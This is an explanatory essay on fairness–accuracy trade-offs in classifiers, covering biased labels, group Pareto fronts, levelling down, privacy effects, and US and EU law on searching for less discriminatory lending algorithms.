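When both classifiers are scored against the true labels, the fairer one beats the current one on every measure in the table. Against the recorded labels, it appears 2.5 points less accurate and no better on equal opportunity. The three wrong labels raise the current classifier's measured accuracy by 1.5 points and lower the fairer one's by the same amount.

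Wrong labels affect training as well as measurement. If they fall at random on group B's good borrowers, a model trained on the records learns 0.9 times each group B member's true chance of repaying. A threshold of 0.5 on its scores then corresponds to a true chance of 0.556, so the bank rejects some people in group B who are more likely than not to repay. Lowering the group's threshold to 0.45 fixes this and raises true accuracy, although measured accuracy falls. Lowering the threshold further, or raising group A's, reduces true accuracy too, so only the first part of the measured trade-off in this example comes from the wrong labels.

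Some researchers attribute the whole trade-off to biased data. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) describe an earlier study in which Wick and others simulated fair labels for the test set and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Leininger and colleagues themselves imagine a world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features such as debt. Groups then have equal base rates, so an accurate classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once.

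Nobody can collect data from that world, so Leininger and colleagues approximate it by using a causal model to adjust the features and outcomes in real data. They then train classifiers under increasingly strict fairness constraints. On the adjusted data, the classifiers met the constraints without losing accuracy, both in simulations and on US mortgage applications. This shows that the adjustment worked as designed, but it cannot show that the imagined world is the right standard for judging mortgages, because the equal base rates come from a value judgment that group differences in repayment are unjust and should not count. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs such a judgment, and they allow for versions in which some causal paths are acceptable.

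In other cases the labels are correct and the base rates still differ. Parikh and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. The lower bound on errors from unequal base rates applies whatever caused the difference, so a classifier with equal positive rates for both sexes would have to miss women with cancer or flag healthy men. Biased labels can explain part or sometimes all of a trade-off, but someone who knows the subject has to establish that the labels are biased.

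*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why group membership may help predict a label. A disease may look different in each group, it may be more common in one group, or doctors may label the groups by different standards. Any of these may be a bias to correct or a real difference to take into account.

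They also prove that removing group information cannot improve accuracy when training and test data come from the same distribution. Removing information that improves predictions lowers accuracy, and a well-trained ordinary model would already ignore information that doesn't. Removal can help only when the training data contain a bias that will be absent later. A benchmark whose test labels have the same bias as its training labels therefore cannot show this benefit, which may be why removal methods have so often failed to beat ordinary training. The proof assumes unlimited data, and a model trained on a small sample might still pick up useless group information.

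### When outcomes are known only for selected people

A university has grades only for the students it admitted, and those grades may be biased. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) study these two problems together in *Don't Throw It Away!*, assuming that true potential is distributed equally across groups and that grades are a biased measure of it.

An earlier method by Kilbertus and others repeatedly retrains an admission rule under a fairness constraint as grades come in. It gives every applicant at least a small chance of admission, so that grades eventually become available for every kind of applicant. To make up for missing grades, it reweights the admitted students, as in the earlier example of a bank that approved one applicant in four. A student admitted with a probability of 2 percent counts as 50 students, so a single surprising grade can change the whole rule. The method also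 doesn't use any of the information available about rejected applicants.

Rateike and colleagues use those applicants' features by training a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables, on everyone who applied. The hidden variables are meant to capture potential but not group, and the admission rule uses them instead of the original features. On synthetic data, the rule came close to the best fair rule and varied little over time. On real data, it was more stable than the earlier method and had higher utility and greater fairness. However, nobody can check on real data whether the hidden variables measure potential, and the assumption of equal potential again determines what counts as fair.

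Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether an existing algorithm is on the front, because they affect both the algorithm's position and the front's, as Liu and colleagues point out in their work on selective labels. Suppose a bank doesn't know whether the people it rejected in group B would have repaid. If most would have, its classifier is less accurate than it looks, and the best possible classifier would approve many more of them. If few would have, the current classifier may already be close to the best. A critic who assumed the first case when judging the classifier and the second when locating the front could be comparing two positions that can't both be correct. Liu and colleagues therefore use the same assumption about the missing outcomes to estimate both.

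### A front for each group's accuracy

Even with correct and complete labels, a front based on overall accuracy can hide who gains and who loses. Another kind of front compares the accuracy, or the loss, in each group. A classifier is on the group front if no other classifier is better for one group without being worse for another. Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, illustrate it with one feature and a single threshold, on synthetic data. With equally large groups, and disparity measured as the difference between the groups' accuracies, four of their thresholds compare as follows:

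| Threshold | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy | Disparity | On the accuracy–disparity front? | On the group front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | yes | no |
| Compromise | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.08 | yes | yes |
| Best for B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.14 | yes | yes |
| Best for A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.28 | no | yes |

The strict equality threshold is on the accuracy–disparity front because no other threshold has zero disparity, yet moving to the compromise would make decisions more accurate for both groups. The threshold that is best for group A is off the front because it is less accurate overall and has more disparity than the one that is best for group B, but every alternative would be worse for group A.

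Balashankar and colleagues recommend the compromise. They compare each group's accuracy with the best that group could have, and look for a point on the group front where the relative shortfalls are small and similar. At the compromise, group A is 14 percent below its best and group B is 18 percent below. This rule allows for one group being harder to predict than another. But if a group is harder to predict because its data are poor, the rule also sets a lower target for that group because of the poor data.

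An ordinary classifier minimizes the sum of the group losses weighted by group size, so its ideal version is on the group front. Adding a fairness penalty can move it off the front. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* shows this with logistic regression on three samples of US employment data. In all three, the models moved away from the front of men's and women's losses as the penalty weight increased. Once a model had left the front, another model of the same type had a lower loss for one sex and no higher loss for the other. The penalty targeted individual fairness, so the experiment does not show how far a demographic parity penalty would move models from the front.

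*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* proposes adjusting the weights of the groups' losses instead of adding a penalty. For any choice of weights, training minimizes the weighted sum, which under mild conditions gives a model on the group front. An outer step then changes the weights to improve the user's chosen fairness measure. With two groups, this amounts to moving along the group front until disparity is lowest. That minimum may be well above zero, as in the table above, where the fairest threshold on the group front has a disparity of 0.08.

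Sometimes the two goals don't conflict. Liu and colleagues give a condition that an analyst can test on data to see whether every algorithm on their fairness–accuracy frontier is also on the group front.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because some or all groups get worse results, as happened with the surgeons in the biography experiment. Critics call this levelling down. Jones and colleagues, who cite work by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell and by Zietlow and others, think this is probably unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Missing more tumors in one group of patients does not make patients in the other group healthier.

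The objection is weaker when the good is scarce. A program with 500 places that gives 20 more of them to one group has to take 20 from the other, so the change is a transfer and not a pure loss. But scarcity doesn't make every loss of accuracy necessary. Places were limited in the hospital program that Auerbach's group studied, and a better algorithm still chose sicker patients from both groups.

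The objection is also weaker when a good is positional, meaning that its value depends on how much of it others have. If an employer interviews candidates in order of their score, lowering inflated scores in one group improves the chances of everyone ranked below them. Loans are partly positional. One person's loan doesn't directly harm another borrower, but borrowers can end up competing if a bank has a fixed lending budget or the local housing market has few homes.

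An engineer can look for levelling down by listing each group's true and false positive rates next to the disparity at every point on the front. If the gap in true positive rates closes because the lower rate rises, at least some people have gained. If it closes only because the higher rate falls, the bank should have a reason to think equality is worth the loss, and should check for a model that does better for both groups.

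### Costs that neither axis shows

A classifier can satisfy parity for each sensitive attribute separately and still treat their combinations very differently. Suppose 100 women and 100 men from each of groups A and B apply to a bank. The bank approves 60 women and 40 men from group A, and 40 women and 60 men from group B. The selection rate is 0.50 for each sex and each group, but it is 0.60 for women from group A and 0.40 for women from group B.

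Unrecorded differences are harder to find. Parikh and colleagues describe two groups of patients with the same disease, where one group's cases are more severe. Training that matches the features of sick patients across groups must give the same internal representation to patients with different degrees of illness, which hides information a doctor may need.

The same score can also mean a different risk in each group. If a model is calibrated in every group, 70 percent of the patients with a score of 0.7 in each group have the condition. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models for recognizing healthy X-rays that had smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. A doctor who reads the score could overestimate the risk for one group and underestimate it for another, even though the groups' error rates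 at the chosen threshold are similar.

Two classifiers at the same point on the front may also disagree about individuals. The bank's original classifier is wrong about 39 of its 200 applicants. Another could approve the same numbers of good and bad borrowers in each group, and so match its accuracy and every disparity measure, while being wrong about 39 different people. The two classifiers would give opposite decisions to 78 applicants, or 39 percent. The decisions these people get depend on the random seed, or on which of two equally good models the bank happened to keep.

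That is an extreme case, but Rateike and colleagues warn that the earlier admission method can give the same applicant very different outcomes depending on its random starting point or when the university stops training. Their own method gives similar utility and fairness from run to run, but this doesn't guarantee that each person gets the same decision. A bank can measure the problem by training a model several times at the chosen setting and counting how many applicants get different decisions.

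Fairness training can also affect privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that the person was a patient at a clinic. Chang and Shokri's earlier study, mostly of decision trees, found that fairness methods made these attacks more successful. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found the opposite for neural networks that classify faces. Across three datasets, five fairness methods and more than 400 models, existing membership inference attacks worked less well on the fairer models, as did attacks that try to infer a person's sensitive attribute. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fairer models having lower confidence on most training examples and less information about the sensitive attribute in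 their features.

They then built stronger attacks, which compare the fairer model's outputs with those of the original. Fairness training changes scores differently for people in the training data than for everyone else, and an attacker with access to both models can use the difference. Publishing a whole front can provide that access. For example, a bank that let outsiders query a weight-conditioned model at any λ would give them both the original classifier and its fairer versions. The bank can avoid this by comparing the points privately and releasing only the classifier it chooses.

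## Choosing a point on the front

After discarding the dominated classifiers, a bank still has to choose among the rest. It can reduce disparity further only by making more wrong decisions, so it needs to know how many more it would accept. The slope of the front gives the price. The table applies the bank's three undominated classifiers from the first example to 10,000 applicants:

| Switch | Extra wrong decisions | Disparity removed | Extra wrong decisions per point removed |
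|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 to 2 | 250 | 13 points | 19 |
| Classifier 2 to 5 (denies everyone) | 1,800 | 12 points | 150 |

If λ weighs the actual gap in decisions against the error rate, the bank will accept up to 100λ more wrong decisions per 10,000 to reduce the gap by one percentage point. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 50 more wrong decisions.

If closing each point of the demographic parity gap adds very many errors, the front may be missing a classifier. With 5,000 applicants in each group, one point of the gap is 50 approvals. Reversing 50 approvals in the favored group removes that point and adds at most 50 errors, so 150 errors per point is far too many. Starting from classifier 2, the bank could close the whole gap this way and keep an accuracy of at least 0.72, compared with 0.60 for denying everyone. But it would have to use group membership in its decisions, which US law restricts.

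Counting extra errors also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the bank loses $5,000 when it approves a defaulter and forgoes $1,000 when it rejects a good borrower. If the 19 extra errors are all rejected borrowers, removing a point of disparity costs the bank $19,000. If they are all defaulters, it costs $95,000. Neither figure includes the applicants' losses.

### Why a limit is easier to set than λ

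Few people could say what λ should be, because the effect of a given value in training depends on the scale of the penalty, as the weights of 30 and 0.05 on Adult showed.

Even when λ applies to the actual gap, its effect depends on group sizes. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the 10,000 applicants, removing one percentage point of disparity means changing only 10 decisions in that group, which adds at most 10 errors. A bank with λ = 0.3 would accept up to 30 more errors per point, so it should close the gap completely if it can adjust decisions by group. With equal groups, removing a point can add up to 50 errors, so the same λ may leave a large gap.

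A small change in λ can also move the bank to a very different classifier, as it does near 1.5.

An accuracy floor or a disparity ceiling is easier to discuss because people can check it against results. The bank would choose classifier 2 with either a floor of 77 percent or a ceiling of 15 points. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting an accuracy threshold first, then looking for the least disparity, because US law calls for comparing alternatives that meet the business need.

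However, a small change in a limit can widen the gap considerably. Raising the floor from 78 to 78.5 percent would force the bank to return to classifier 1, which would more than double the gap, from 12 to 25 points. The bank should therefore compare the classifiers on either side of a limit before setting it.

### How people choose

In an early experiment on fairness preferences, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause asked lay people to compare pairs of algorithms that predicted reoffending or skin cancer, using each person's earlier answers to select the next pair. Demographic parity matched people's choices best, although Hardt and colleagues had considered it a poor measure. Han and colleagues, who developed You Only Debias Once, cite the same work for the finding that people put accuracy before fairness when the stakes are high.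 This ranking doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. Someone who puts accuracy first might still accept 19 more errors to remove a point of disparity.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions make this choice for lending models. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their firm removed one input at a time and retrained. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1 to 2 percent, which is an accuracy floor.

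Firms seldom had a fixed limit on how much performance they would give up for fairness. Staff responsible for model performance debated it with fair lending staff, and business executives made the final decision. Some modelers would accept no loss at all. One interviewee described modelers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 when the original scored 0.50 on the KS statistic, a measure of how well scores separate defaulters from other borrowers. Another had heard modelers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, though that is far below the sampling error of any realistic test set. Yet firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, and two interviewees thought it unjust to tolerate such losses before retraining but not in exchange for fairness.

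One institution used a different kind of ceiling. It considered a model low-risk if the model's predictions did not widen the historical differences in default rates between groups. This rule permits whatever disparity the base rates produce, including any that comes from biased records.

Black and colleagues recruited people partly through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

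### Less discriminatory alternatives

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if it never mentions the group and nobody intended the result. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe three steps in such a case:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact.
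2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

For a classifier, the alternative in step 3 is a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups, usually in selection rates. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, equate step 3 with showing that the current algorithm is not on the front.

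That works if the alternative has to be at least as accurate. If it only has to be comparably accurate, even a classifier on the front can have a less discriminatory alternative. Classifier 2 is 2.5 points less accurate than classifier 1, and its gap is less than half as large. It counts as an alternative to classifier 1 if a loss of three points is allowed, but not if the limit is two points or if accuracy must be equal.

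US authorities have not settled on one standard for judging alternatives. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has rejected that requirement for housing. In 2020, HUD said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

A plaintiff's model can also look better than it is. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) imagine a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the old data and everyone who applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for lending. They conclude that a court should ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants. The usual check is to test the model on data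 nobody used to build it, but a plaintiff may already have seen all the data in the case.

### How far a firm must search

Black and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that firms should have to search for alternatives with less disparity before they deploy a model. Such an alternative will often exist, because many models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. The firm has the data and already tries many versions during development, whereas a plaintiff may have neither the data nor the expertise. Black and colleagues would expect a firm to spend more on the search when the disparity is larger.

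Laufer and colleagues show that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This partly supports skeptics who object that a search could go on forever because another attempt might always find something better. But a firm that knew the population's true distribution could efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model, so the hardness result is a weak defense if the law counts only significant improvements. Laufer and colleagues also note that Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) use an exact optimization method to search for alternatives for linear classifiers.

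A firm might also argue that different base rates make a trade-off inevitable. Laufer and colleagues show that this defense works only for very accurate models. In the bank's case, someone who knew every outcome could reach demographic parity with 90 percent accuracy, so base rates alone cannot justify the gap between groups in a classifier that is 80.5 percent accurate. Laufer and colleagues caution that it may be that no real model can achieve both parity and 90 percent accuracy.

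They then tested a simple search on the Adult dataset. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data and picked the version with the smallest gap on separate evaluation data. The table compares that version's test results with the average version's. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

| Model | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility |
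|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | −1.0 | +0.012 |

The random forest improved on both measures. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little disparity to begin with, no reduction was significant. So an alternative may exist but offer an improvement too small to matter or to detect.

The random forest that looked fairest on the evaluation data was the fairest on the test data only 37 percent of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for that.

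Retraining with different random seeds is also a weaker way to search for fairer models than training with a fairness penalty. On the Adult dataset, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty removed most of the gap between men and women, adding about 16 wrong decisions per 10,000 for each point of the gap it removed. A firm that only changes random seeds could miss a trade-off that a court would consider reasonable.

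Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when a firm should stop retraining. The firm divides the cost of training one more model by the value it places on reducing disparity by one unit, and stops when the expected improvement from another model is smaller than that figure. Their algorithm calculates an upper bound on the expected improvement, which the firm could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain per new model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

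Whether 60 models are enough still depends on the cost of training and how much the firm values reducing disparity. If training each model costs $50 and the firm values a point of disparity at $10,000, it should continue as long as it expects the next model to reduce disparity by at least 0.005 points. The guarantee covers only the retraining procedure that the firm chose, so other inputs or training methods could still give a better model.

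### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings.

The monitor calculated the uncertainty in Upstart's performance measure and counted any alternative within that range as comparable. Several of these had less disparity. Upstart replied that the recommended approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and declined to adopt it. The two sides could not agree on how to compare the models. The process took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

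In their 2024 paper, Black and colleagues treat this case as evidence that even a limited search can succeed and that the company should search from the start. The case is weaker evidence that the alternatives were equally good, because a range based on uncertainty widens when there are fewer test cases. With 1,000 cases, the 95 percent range around the bank's accuracy of 0.805 is about 2.5 percentage points either way, nearly enough to count classifier 2 as equal to classifier 1. Testing both models on the same large set of applicants would give a more precise answer, but the parties would still have to agree on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

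### Using the sensitive attribute to correct disparity

US law also prohibits disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race. Group thresholds do this explicitly, so the best possible front may include points that a US lender cannot lawfully use. A classifier on the front that Wilms and Heitz calculate with group thresholds has no equally effective alternative with less disparity. If a classifier lies below that front, a better rule exists, but it may be unlawful.

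The status of fairness penalties is less clear, because they use group membership in training but not necessarily in decisions. Many lenders avoid them. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that firms often withhold demographic data from modelers and have a separate team test for disparity. At some firms, the modelers could not see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another institution gives modelers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, so that they cannot infer the demographic data from repeated runs.

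Lenders often do not record race for loans other than mortgages. For testing, many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described in a white paper.

Black and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that comparing finished models by their racial impact is lawful, because it does not make any individual's decision depend on race. They acknowledge that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. A cautious US lender would therefore vary inputs and settings without using group data, and measure disparity only when choosing among the finished models. This search may miss much of the front that training with a fairness penalty could reach.

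Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems for scoring people's credit, and the special categories include ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age. Providers may use these data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not authorize different thresholds for different groups.

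### US disparate-impact rules in late 2026

The CFPB used to encourage lenders to search for less discriminatory models, but it reversed its position in 2026 with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test" for disparate impact and states that the Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The effects test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order of April 2025 had told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

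The rule does not change the statute. Courts have consistently read it as covering disparate impact, according to Black and colleagues' interview study. It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's new reading. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule.

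Other laws still apply, including the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

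A lender can therefore still face a claim over a model with an avoidable disparity, but has less reason to expect a federal examiner to ask about it. This change may matter more than the lawsuits, because interviewees said that examinations did much more than private litigation to make firms test models and look for alternatives.

### Whether accuracy and fairness belong on one scale

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), Cooper and Abrams object that research on the trade-off takes for granted that accuracy and fairness oppose each other, that mathematical equality can stand for fairness, and that accuracy and fairness can be measured apart from history. If past discrimination shaped the labels, counting the "wrong decisions" made for the sake of fairness treats some corrections of that discrimination as errors. The bank example with mislabeled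 borrowers had this problem, since the fairer classifier was also more accurate on the true labels.

The law gives some support to the view that a firm should not accept unfairness just to save money. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an early employment case, a federal appeals court held that avoiding the administrative expense of eliminating discrimination is not a valid business purpose. But the doctrine also lets a firm justify a disparity by business need, and courts have rejected alternatives that cost too much. Courts therefore do weigh fairness against cost, but the doctrine does not specify how much cost justifies a given disparity.

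The main argument for putting accuracy and disparity on a common scale is that any choice of classifier already implies an exchange rate between them. A bank that picks classifier 2 acts as if reducing disparity by one point were worth between 19 and 150 extra wrong decisions per 10,000. If the bank states this rate, applicants and regulators can dispute it, and the bank can notice if it accepts 19 extra errors per point for one product but refuses 5 for another. The stated rate may still be wrong, and stating it does not correct biased labels.

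People who reject a common scale can still use the front to discard dominated classifiers, which requires no price.
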